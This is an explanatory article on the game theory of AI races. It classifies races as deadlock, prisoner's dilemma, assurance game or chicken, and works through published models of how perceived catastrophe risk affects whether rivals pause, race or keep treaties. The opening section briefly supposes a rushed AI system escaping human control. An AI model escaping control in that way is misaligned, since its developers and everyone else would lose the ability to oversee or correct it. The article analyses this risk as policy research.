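# How beliefs about the difficulty of AI alignment shape the incentives to race

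## What kind of game is an AI race?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The leading companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most writers focus on the United States and China as the competing states. Haste is unusually dangerous in this field because a developer in a hurry tests its system less and understands it less well, and a sufficiently capable system that escaped human control could harm its maker as badly as anyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of those three companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

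People who accept that AI is dangerous often add that nobody should stop, because a rival would then get there first. Whether that follows depends on how large each rival thinks the danger is. Someone who sees little risk has every reason to race, while someone who is sure that a rushed system would destroy its maker gains nothing by building it first. For the many in between, the sensible choice can depend on what the rival will do, which is the kind of problem game theory studies.

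### Two rivals and four outcomes

In a simple starting model of an AI race, two rivals each choose once between racing, which means developing at full speed with less care, and pausing until safety catches up. Real developers have many options between these two and choose repeatedly over years. In the simple model, each player faces four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, only the player races, or only the rival races.

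A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the concept does not predict which one they will end up in. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it.

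When the players meet only once, such games can be sorted by how each player ranks the four outcomes, regardless of the exact payoffs, as Oye (1985) pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Five such rankings cover most of the debate about AI.

| Game | A player's ranking, best to worst | Best reply | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | race alone, both race, both pause, pause alone | race, whatever the rival does | both race |
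| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone, both pause, both race, pause alone | race, whatever the rival does | both race |
| Assurance game | both pause, race alone, both race, pause alone | do what the rival does | both pause, or both race |
| Harmony | both pause, race alone, pause alone, both race | pause, whatever the rival does | both pause |
| Chicken | race alone, both pause, pause alone, both race | do the opposite of the rival | one races, the other pauses |

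In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both get lighter sentences if both keep quiet than if both inform. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, hunters surround a stag. They all eat well if everyone holds his place, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to chase a passing rabbit. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. An AI race would resemble chicken if two developers rushing were so much more dangerous than one that a developer would rather let its rival go ahead than rush too.

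The table shows only one of the rankings that count as Harmony. In all of them, pausing is the better choice whether the other player pauses or races. Oye requires something stronger, that a player prefer pausing alone to racing alone, and few people would claim that of an AI race.

The same two players can be in different games over different decisions. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. If an arsenal costs 1 to build, and a side that has one can take 2 from a side that does not, then building alone has a payoff of 1, mutual restraint 0, mutual building −1 and restraint alone −2. These payoffs make the decision to build a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to fire the weapons is an assurance game. A side that strikes first suffers retaliation, which leaves it with −2 in the essay's example, so it would rather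 have peace at 0. But if the enemy is certain to strike, it does better to strike too (−4) than to wait (−5).

### The argument over the label

Most people who say that the AI race cannot stop have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, whether or not they use the term. The label is still in use among specialists. At the research institute RAND, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws up the same matrix as a fair picture of the view that one's own side should race, and then attacks that view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work.)

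Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything, is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A state has a strategic motive to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage, and they think war and loss of control are most likely in that same situation. They conclude that each side should prefer a mutual pause to winning the race. This conclusion depends on their estimate of the danger, because if the danger is small enough, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma again.

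Companies and governments are racing, but this doesn't show which game they are playing, because both players racing is an equilibrium in three of the games in the table. Oye relays the advice that, on seeing conflict, one should suspect deadlock before asking why the players missed a joint gain. With AI, it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that racing serves the players' interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) grants that the developers call it a race and act accordingly, but argues that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". Identifying the game requires knowing how the players rank the outcomes, which depends on what they think would happen if they won.

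### Why the difficulty of alignment matters twice

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Alignment difficulty is how much time, effort and performance developers must give up to align an advanced system. If the difficulty is low, a rushed system will probably behave well anyway. If it is high, a rushed system is likely to go wrong, so racing puts everyone's future at risk, including the racer's.

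The difficulty of alignment also affects how much a developer must give up to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what careful development involves: collecting better data, testing, research into social effects and sometimes new technical work to make the system reliable. All of this takes time and money that a less careful rival can use to move faster. The product may also perform worse or earn less. A self-driving car with a speed limit is safer but slower, and a company that declines to build some kinds of facial recognition forgoes the revenue. The speed or performance that a developer gives up for safety is usually called the safety tax.

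These two effects pull in opposite directions. If making a system safe takes an extra week, both rivals can spare the week, and skipping it adds little risk. If it takes three years, skipping the work is far more dangerous, but a developer that does the work while its rival does not will fall three years behind. Rivals may therefore not grow more careful when they learn that alignment is hard. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of this trade-off between speed and safety. The tax is most extreme in the two-choice game, where a player that pauses while its rival races gives up the prize altogether.

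### What the players believe

Three payoffs and one probability describe the choice. W is what a player gets from winning safely, L is what it gets when the rival wins safely, and D is what it gets from disaster. Each is relative to a mutual pause, which counts as zero. W is positive and D is negative, usually by a lot. L is negative if the winner will dominate the loser, though Roussel and colleagues allow for a loser who shares in the benefits. The probability q, called the perceived catastrophe risk, is the chance a player gives to disaster if somebody deploys a system built in a race.

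A player that races alone gets the disaster payoff D with probability q and the winning payoff W otherwise, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)W + qD. A player that pauses alone has a lower expected payoff, (1 − q)L + qD. It faces the same risk of disaster, because the rival's system can ruin both players, but it has no chance of winning. If both race and are evenly matched, each gets D if disaster occurs and otherwise has an even chance of W or L.

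Discussions of "the risk" often treat four separate things as one. One is the true probability of disaster, a fact about the technology that no player can look up and that doesn't directly affect anyone's decision. A company whose leaders put q at 2 percent will act on that estimate even if the true figure is 40 percent. Askell and colleagues therefore define every payoff relative to the player's beliefs. On their account, changing what a developer does requires either changing the world, for instance by rewarding care, or giving the developer evidence about how the world already is.

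The probability of losing control, q, is easy to confuse with D, the perceived damage from losing it. Two governments may both put q at 10 percent, but they will still choose differently if one imagines extinction and the other a bad accident followed by a clean-up. Formal models differ in which quantity they vary. The essay on the prisoner's dilemma varies the probability. Roussel and colleagues fix the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent and vary the perceived damage from losing control, while other models combine both into a single figure for expected damage. A writer who reports that perceived risk is rising could mean either quantity, and a poll about probabilities is no evidence about D.

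The last of the four is how much a pause would help. The simplest models assume that a mutual pause removes the danger, and some pessimists would find this the least plausible assumption. They may think alignment is so hard that a five-year pause would bring no progress on it, or expect somebody outside the agreement to keep going. Such a person can have a very high q and still have little interest in pausing. Payoffs are measured relative to a mutual pause, which is set at zero, so if a pause leaves much of the danger in place, every other outcome looks better by comparison.

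### How a shared danger changes the game

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, gave an early account of how such beliefs affect cooperation between AI companies. They named five factors that make a company more willing to take care when its rivals might not. The company may trust its rivals more, value mutual care more highly, lose less if it takes care and its rivals don't do the same, or gain less by cheating. The fifth factor is "shared downside", meaning that the worse a company expects things to go if everyone cuts corners, the more reason it has to cooperate. In its own summary, OpenAI concluded that identifying how AI systems could fail without adequate precautions makes companies more likely to agree not to release systems that lack them.

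The argument is sound but incomplete. In a prisoner's dilemma, making the mutual race slightly worse doesn't change either side's choice, because racing is still the best reply to whatever the other side does. The danger has to be large enough to change how the sides rank the outcomes. If a single racer can cause a catastrophe, the danger lowers the value of racing alone and pausing alone as well as the mutual race, and only the mutual pause is unaffected.

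As perceived risk rises, players rank the mutual pause higher. In deadlock, it ranks third, below racing alone and the mutual race. When it overtakes the mutual race, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and when it also overtakes racing alone, the game becomes an assurance game. The game becomes harmony when pausing alone, previously the worst outcome, also overtakes the mutual race. Bruns (2018), writing about shared resources, describes how the same changes in ranking turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt (another name for the assurance game) and then into a game without conflict.

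*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates the first of these changes with a laboratory game about AI development. In each round, a player earns 2 points if both develop unsafely, 1 if both develop safely, 2.4 for being unsafe alone and 0.6 for being safe alone. These payoffs on their own make each round a deadlock, but unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding the final loss, so once the risk of that loss passes about 13 percent, both would have done better if both had been safe.

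*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models one decision at different levels of danger. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one again. A party that starts the process gains 1, and each process started does an expected damage of r to both parties. When r is 1/4, each party does better by starting whatever the other does, and both get 1/2 if both start, compared with 0 if neither does, so the game is deadlock. When r is 3/4, each still does better by starting whatever the other does, but both get −1/2 if both start, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 3/2, starting does a party more harm than good whatever the other does, so both do best by not starting.

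The assurance game is missing from that sequence because Conitzer assumes that the two dangers add up. He then tries the opposite assumption, that a second process adds no danger to the first, and compares the situation to a duplex house that may or may not be extremely flammable. Both tenants like candles. If the house is flammable, one tenant's candles will burn it down, so a tenant whose neighbour is already lighting candles is no safer for abstaining. With r still at 3/2, both abstaining is an equilibrium, and so is both lighting candles. Conitzer finds the second equilibrium crazy, and his best explanation for how tenants would reach it is habit. They always used to light tiny candles, which did no harm, and they kept expecting each other to light candles after the shops began to sell only very large ones.

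## How likely must catastrophe seem before restraint can hold?

Conitzer's examples show that the game changes as the danger grows. Since 2025, several authors have calculated where it changes by assigning values to W, L, D and q. Their answers differ mainly because they disagree about what happens while both sides hold back.

### The simplest threshold

Vaughn Papenhausen gives the simplest calculation in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence will defeat any later one or stop anyone from building it, so only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A side that races alone is certain to win, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If neither races, neither wins and there is no disaster.

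A player that breaks a mutual pause expects (1 − q)W + qD, as before, and one that keeps it gets 0. D is negative, so write |D| for its size. Breaking the pause pays when (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, and the two choices are equally good when

q = W / (W + |D|).

The catastrophe threshold is the perceived likelihood of catastrophe above which each side would keep to a mutual pause as long as the other did, rather than break it.

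There is also a lower boundary, between deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma. A player in a mutual race expects (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD. That is better than a mutual pause while q is below

(W + L) / (W + L + 2|D|).

Deadlock therefore requires W to be larger than |L|. If losing is at least as bad as winning is good, an even chance of each is worth zero or less, and both players prefer the pause even when there is no risk of catastrophe. Papenhausen's main version sets L equal to −W, so it begins with a prisoner's dilemma.

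Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −4 and disaster −90. The lower boundary is then 6/186, or about 3.2 percent, and the catastrophe threshold is 10/100, or 10 percent. These are a player's payoffs at three levels of perceived risk:

| Perceived risk (q) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 8 | 1.14 | −5.72 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −1.65 | −8.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
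| 20% | 0 | −10 | −15.6 | −21.2 | Assurance game |

Even at 20 percent, a player whose rival is racing does better to race too (−15.6) than to pause (−21.2). In this model the same is true at any risk short of certainty. The danger is q whether one side races or both do, so a player that joins in gains a chance of winning and adds no risk. (Whether a second racer really adds no risk is a separate question.)

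Changing L moves the lower boundary but not the threshold. If the loser shared in the benefits and L were 4, deadlock would last until about 7.2 percent. If L were −10, there would be no deadlock. The threshold stays at 10 percent in both cases because a player considering breaking a mutual pause compares a world without superintelligence to one in which it built superintelligence first, and the rival doesn't win in either.

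The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence cannot work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but people worried about AI safety think that building a superintelligence is the same as "firing" it. A country that held back while its rival built one in secret would have no way to retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if one puts the chance of doom "well north of 50%". By Papenhausen's formula, the threshold is 50 percent only if disaster is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

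Papenhausen is right that the fear of losing cannot turn this assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it affects whether the players reach a mutual pause, because each must decide without being sure what the other will do. In the example, at a perceived risk of 20 percent, a player does best to pause if it thinks its rival is at least 36 percent likely to pause. If losing were much worse, with L at −50 instead of −4, the player would need to be 71 percent sure. Just above the threshold, at a perceived risk of 11 percent, it would need to be 86 percent sure even with L at −4. So crossing the threshold makes a mutual pause possible, but not yet likely. Papenhausen similarly argues that above the threshold a treaty strictly needs no enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

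The essay compares this game to an early worry that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Physicists calculated before the test that the probability was small. If it had been large enough, the countries able to build a bomb would also have been in an assurance game.

### When restraint means going slower

In Papenhausen's model, nobody builds superintelligence during a mutual pause. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead assumes that AGI is certain to arrive and that exactly one of two countries will build it first. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk.

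The country that gets there first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller but still positive payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse of the technology, loss of control and war between great powers.

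A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, and it pays c. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, two countries at the baseline pace expect 70 each. A country that accelerates alone expects 82 − c, so restraint can hold once c exceeds 12. At c = 5, accelerating alone yields 77, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 20, it yields 62, and the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

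The temptation to accelerate is smaller than in Papenhausen's model because a country that holds back still has a good chance of winning. Even if accelerating made victory certain, with x close to zero, the country would gain only half the difference between A and B.

Neither deadlock nor harmony can occur in the RAND model. Both countries always prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration, because when both accelerate, their chances stay equal and both bear c. But once one country has accelerated, the other bears c whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate too and improve its chances. Abraham and colleagues find a game in which restraint is the only equilibrium if the slower country is more likely to be first, but they consider this unrealistic.

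The probability of disaster doesn't appear separately in the condition because c already includes it. A value of 12 for c could mean a 2 percent chance of losing 600 or a 10 percent chance of losing 120. A government that learned disaster was less likely but more destructive might therefore have no reason to change course.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with repeated rounds, in which both countries earn an interim return from their existing AI in each round before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round and each country commits to one pace throughout. If a country that accelerates alone earns 1 more per round than it would under mutual restraint, c must exceed 21 rather than 12 for restraint to hold. Commercial profits from existing AI can thus make restraint harder to sustain, even when everyone agrees about the danger.

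The ability to respond has the opposite effect. Suppose both countries promise to stay at the baseline pace until one breaks the promise, and then to accelerate for good. If the interim returns are the same at either pace, the country that breaks the promise gains a head start for only one round, and c needs to exceed just 1.2. But this holds only if the rival notices within a round, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that mistrust would probably persist without ways to verify what the other side is doing.

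### A frontrunner and a laggard

The countries in the RAND model are equally capable. Roussel and colleagues allow one to be ahead. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ measures uncertainty. With no lead, its chance is one half. With a lead equal to σ, it is 73 percent. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula one state always wins, so a larger σ only means that luck matters more.

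A state that races gains speed by giving up safety. Its safety level, s, is 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. It gains 1 − s, or 0.15, on its rival. If two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 percent of the time. The pausing state wins the rest of the time, and its system is safe.

A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is a loss of C, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. This advantage is how much better winning is than losing, as a share of the value of winning. It runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. Roussel and colleagues call it W, but it is different from the prize W in the earlier example, which is how much better winning is than a mutual pause and can be any positive number.

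Each state has two thresholds. The first is the cost of disaster above which it will keep to a mutual pause:

C = advantage × (1 − e^(−k)) × rival's chance / (1 − s) − 1.

The second is the cost above which it will pause even if its rival races:

C = s × advantage × (e^k − 1) × rival's chance / (1 − s) − 1.

Here k is (1 − s)/σ, and the rival's chance is its chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the states are equal, the advantage is 1 and σ is 0.1, then k is 1.5. The first threshold is then 0.777 × 0.5 / 0.15 − 1, or about 1.6, and the second is 0.85 × 3.48 × 0.5 / 0.15 − 1, or about 8.9. Each state expects 0.5 under a mutual pause. If one races when C is 1.6, it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.6), which is also 0.5 and so confirms the first threshold.

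In this model, two equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma when disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and in an assurance game when it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad. Above that, each does best to pause whatever the other does, because a state that pauses sometimes still wins and so prevents the disaster. Papenhausen's model has no such region unless disaster is certain, because a side that pauses alone has no chance of winning.

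The thresholds for equal states depend heavily on the other two quantities:

| Winner's advantage | σ | C needed for a mutual pause to hold | C needed to pause against a racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly halves the first threshold and lowers the second by about three quarters, because cutting corners helps less when the outcome depends more on luck. Leaving the loser with 30 percent of the winner's payoff has about the same effect on the first threshold but a much smaller effect on the second.

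The threshold for C also depends on the 15 percent risk from racing. If the risk were 5 percent, C would have to exceed 2.9 for a mutual pause to hold, and at 30 percent it would have to exceed only 0.6. However, this comparison changes speed as well as risk, because in the formula a riskier race is also a faster one.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds", according to which outcomes are equilibria:

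- In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both to race. It includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are equilibria, as in an assurance game.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both to pause.

Subversion requires a substantial lead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, with the advantage at 1 and σ at 0.1. Once C, the cost of disaster, exceeds about 1, the frontrunner will pause even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard, which has only a 10 percent chance under a mutual pause, will keep racing until C exceeds about 3.7. Above that, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other very much, since the laggard knows the frontrunner will pause in any case. When the states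 are equal, a mutual pause can hold at a much lower C, but it depends on trust until C reaches 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues present this as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence. But in their formulas, a mutual pause ends with one state building superintelligence safely and winning. Their thresholds are therefore a better fit for an agreement to develop it carefully than for a moratorium.

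### Breaking an agreement that already exists

Rivals with a treaty face a slightly different decision. A state that wants to cheat must do it secretly, and if the other side finds out, both will race. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model this decision in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees. The series proposes fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the owner had used the chip for, or block uses that the treaty forbids.

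In the model, keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each state. Winning a race safely is worth U, which is greater than 1, and either losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state that cheats has an expected payoff of U × (1 − q) × m, where q is the chance of catastrophe and m is the state's chance of winning the race that follows. The treaty is stable if this payoff is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie set U at 1.5. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it somewhere between 2 and 10, and a state content with what it has would put it near 1. If q, the perceived risk of catastrophe, is 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if m, the state's perceived chance of winning, is above 74 percent. This threshold is sensitive to U. If U is 2, it falls to 56 percent, though raising q to 33 percent would bring it back to about 75 percent.

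If the perceived risk of disaster is high enough, a state does better by keeping the treaty than by cheating, even if it is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U, where U is the value of winning if keeping the treaty is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U. If U is 1.5, the threshold is 33 percent rather than 67 percent. This makes their case for a treaty stronger than they state, because a lower perceived risk is enough to deter cheating. Papenhausen's threshold is the same one in different notation: the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from disaster. Relative to keeping the treaty, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 1, so the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third.

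Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Papenhausen's essay, thinks any such treaty would be extremely unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. In this model, easy breakout means a high m. Lowering m would greatly reduce the perceived risk of catastrophe needed to deter cheating. With the values from the first example (10, −4 and −90), a state that was sure to win after cheating would be deterred only by a perceived risk above 10 percent. If its chance of winning were 74 percent, a risk of 6.6 percent would be enough. If the other side noticed immediately and the chances were even, 3.2 percent would be enough. This equals the boundary of deadlock, because a state whose cheating is noticed at once has exchanged a mutual pause for a mutual race.

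Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. If the chips only report what they do, the other side can respond quickly, which keeps m close to one half. But both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready for a sudden and dangerous race. If the chips enforce the rules themselves, cheating is much harder, but a state that bypassed the controls could get far ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked.

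They also suggest that a state already ahead might sign even if it had an 80 percent chance of winning. On their own central figures it would not, because 80 percent is above the 74 percent threshold, and the perceived risk would have to be about 17 percent for it to sign. The laggard could also offer concessions to make the treaty worth more to the leader.

Aarne and Petrie point out a weakness in their model that also affects the other models. A state with a very large lead could use some of it to work more carefully, which would lower q, the risk of disaster from breaking an agreement. Models that hold this risk fixed regardless of how far ahead the cheater expects to get will therefore overstate how much fear of disaster restrains a state with a big advantage.

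### How bad it is to lose

The four models differ most over whether the fear of losing makes restraint harder. The answer depends on what would happen if both sides held back and what would happen after one of them stopped.

| Model | If both hold back | If one side stops holding back | Effect of a worse defeat on the temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papenhausen | Nobody builds the system | That side wins for certain, safely or not | None |
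| Abraham and colleagues | One side wins safely, at even odds | That side is more likely to win, and both pay c | Stronger |
| Roussel and colleagues | One side wins safely, with the frontrunner favoured | That side is more likely to win, with a risk of disaster if it does | Stronger |
| Aarne and Petrie | The treaty continues | Both race, and the cheater has a head start | Weaker, if the value of losing can vary |

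The effect can be large, as the values 10, −4 and −90 show. Suppose that under mutual restraint both sides develop the system carefully and one still wins safely, while a side that races alone always wins. Each side then expects 3 from mutual restraint, and racing alone is better only if q is below 7 percent. If losing were worth −50 instead of −4, mutual restraint would carry an even chance of ruinous defeat and an expected payoff of −20, so racing alone would be better until q reached 30 percent. In the treaty model, making defeat this much worse has the opposite effect. A cheater with a 74 percent chance of winning would expect a loss even if q were zero, because the 26 percent chance of defeat would outweigh the possible gain from winning.

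The belief that the United States must not let China win, or the reverse, may therefore be a reason to race or a reason to keep a treaty. If the alternative to racing is a careful contest that the rival might win, it is a reason to race. If the alternative is a halt that both sides can monitor, it is a reason not to start a race one could lose. Papenhausen's claim that L doesn't affect the threshold is correct for a complete halt whose breaker is sure to win, but it doesn't apply to either of these cases.

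In all four models, both players also perceive the same risk. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, and rivals with different beliefs need a separate analysis.

### What the players value

Papenhausen's threshold depends only on the ratio of |D| to W. If disaster were ten times worse relative to the prize, the threshold would fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Two people who agree that q is 5 percent can therefore disagree about whether a mutual pause could hold without either being wrong about the technology. Papenhausen regards nine to one as a conservative ratio, since disaster would mean the complete loss of human control and probably extinction, but this is a value judgement that others have made differently.

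In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society with no rivals should run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. He assumes throughout that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, and finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer.

In Jones's model, if running the AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, the society should run it for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction. If extra wealth loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk. With a coefficient of 3, the acceptable risk is 2 percent. When the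 coefficient is 2 or higher, there is a limit to how well off anyone can be, so even infinite consumption would not justify a large gamble. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the society should not run the AI at all under any of the three coefficients.

Jones finds an important exception when AI also prevents deaths. The benefit is then of the same kind as the loss, so a much larger risk can be worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reasons similarly, considering only the interests of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Under many of his assumptions, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting.

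On this view, a pause leads to more deaths, and a disaster takes from each person only the years they would have had before dying of old age. Both considerations bring W and |D| closer together. If winning were worth 90 and disaster −90, the threshold would be 50 percent, where Ash puts it. A commenter on the essay raised this objection, pointing out that fast progress could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Papenhausen replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be. If so, a company could be in a prisoner's dilemma at a level of perceived risk that would put its government in an assurance game.

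The value of winning may also rise with the risk. Jones notes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances in which it could make people enormously richer. Suppose a government responds to evidence of more powerful systems by raising its estimate of q from 5 to 10 percent and doubling the value it places on winning from 10 to 20. The threshold then rises from 10 to about 18 percent, so the government would still break a mutual pause even though it now thinks disaster is twice as likely.

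## If the rival races anyway, does fear of catastrophe restrain anyone?

The catastrophe threshold applies to a player whose rival is pausing. Many people who want to race don't expect their rival to pause, so they see a choice between racing and letting the rival race alone. In Papenhausen's model, racing is then the better choice unless the player thinks catastrophe is certain. Tan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that if a disaster would hurt both rivals equally, its size doesn't affect either one's decision to deploy first.

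### Why the disaster cancels out

In Tan's model, two states are developing AGI, and the race ends when one of them deploys it. That state, the leader, pays an investment cost I. If the system is safe, it is worth V, and the other state, the follower, receives a share S of that value. If the system isn't safe, both states suffer the full cost of the disaster. With q for the chance of disaster and |D| for its cost, the expected payoffs are

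leader: (1 − q)(1 − S)V − q|D| − I

follower: (1 − q)SV − q|D|.

Both payoffs contain −q|D|, so it drops out when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − q)).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He expects S to be close to zero, because the first state to control AGI would dominate the other.

Suppose that AGI is worth 10, the investment costs 1, the follower gets nothing, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs 90. The leader then expects −11 and the follower −18. If the disaster were ten times worse, they would expect −173 and −180. Leading is better by 7 in both cases.

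The probability of disaster doesn't cancel completely, because a more likely disaster makes the prize less likely. But the effect is weak. In the example, leading stays better than following until q reaches 90 percent. Tan's claim that higher catastrophic risk does not deter the race is exactly true if risk means how bad the disaster would be, but only roughly true if it means how likely the disaster is.

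In the example, a state deploys although it expects to lose 11 by doing so. Tan's name for the conditions under which this happens is the "suicide region". Its lower end is the value of V at which leading becomes better than following, which is 1.25 here. Its upper end is the value at which the leader's expected payoff reaches zero:

V = (I + q|D|) / ((1 − S)(1 − q)),

or 23.75. If the disaster were ten times worse, the upper end would rise to about 226 and the lower end would stay where it was. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of cases in which a state deploys at an expected loss.

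Tan considers this consistent with the events of 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up while experts were warning of extinction. The events are consistent with it, but governments that thought the danger was small would have behaved the same way.

### What a state gets by waiting

Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that could launch a first strike, but doesn't, survives, and Tan sets its payoff at about zero. If q is now the chance that the strike fails to disarm the enemy, striking first is worthwhile only if

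V > (I + q|D|) / (1 − q).

The worse a nuclear war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before it strikes, because holding back helps it avoid that war. In the AI race, holding back doesn't protect a state if its rival races anyway, because the rival's system can ruin it too.

The two cases differ only in the payoff for waiting, which is 0 in the nuclear standoff and −q|D| in the AI race. But −q|D| applies only if the rival deploys. If neither state deploys AGI, there is no disaster, and waiting is also worth 0. The condition for deploying is then the same as the condition for a first strike. Without the investment cost, that condition gives Papenhausen's catastrophe threshold, q = V / (V + |D|), where (1 − q)V equals q|D|. A state in the suicide region is therefore usually in an assurance game. It would prefer that nobody deployed, but it deploys because it expects its rival to.

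Tan partly acknowledges this. Abraham and colleagues found that restraint can be stable if a disaster would be harmful enough, but Tan says they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already racing and take the rival's acceleration as given. The two results are compatible. But Tan goes too far when he concludes that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In an assurance game, an agreement can work without changing the payoffs if it convinces each side that the other will hold back.

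The severity of the disaster matters again as soon as a state is less than certain about its rival, because a worse disaster means the state must be surer that the rival will deploy before it deploys itself. Suppose a state believes that, if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability p and otherwise nobody will. With Tan's payoffs and the same numbers, waiting is worth −18p and deploying is worth −11, so the state deploys only if p is above 61 percent. If the disaster were ten times worse, p would have to be above 96 percent.

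### If waiting makes the system safer

A state may pause only temporarily, to gain more time for safety work. In Tan's model, the chance of disaster falls as research time τ accumulates, according to q = e^(−λτ), where λ measures how quickly researchers learn to make the system safe. But he derives the cancellation by comparing a leader and a follower at the same moment, not by comparing deploying now with deploying later.

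Suppose the risk halves each year, from 20 percent now to 10 percent in a year. If neither state deploys now, each has an even chance of being the one to deploy next year. The one that deploys then expects −1 and the other expects −9, for an average of −5. Deploying now is still worth −11, and letting the rival deploy now is worth −18. A state therefore does better to wait if it thinks its rival is less than 46 percent likely to deploy now. If the disaster were ten times worse, it would do better to wait unless that chance was above 93 percent. The size of the disaster matters even though somebody is sure to deploy in this example, because waiting makes the disaster less likely.

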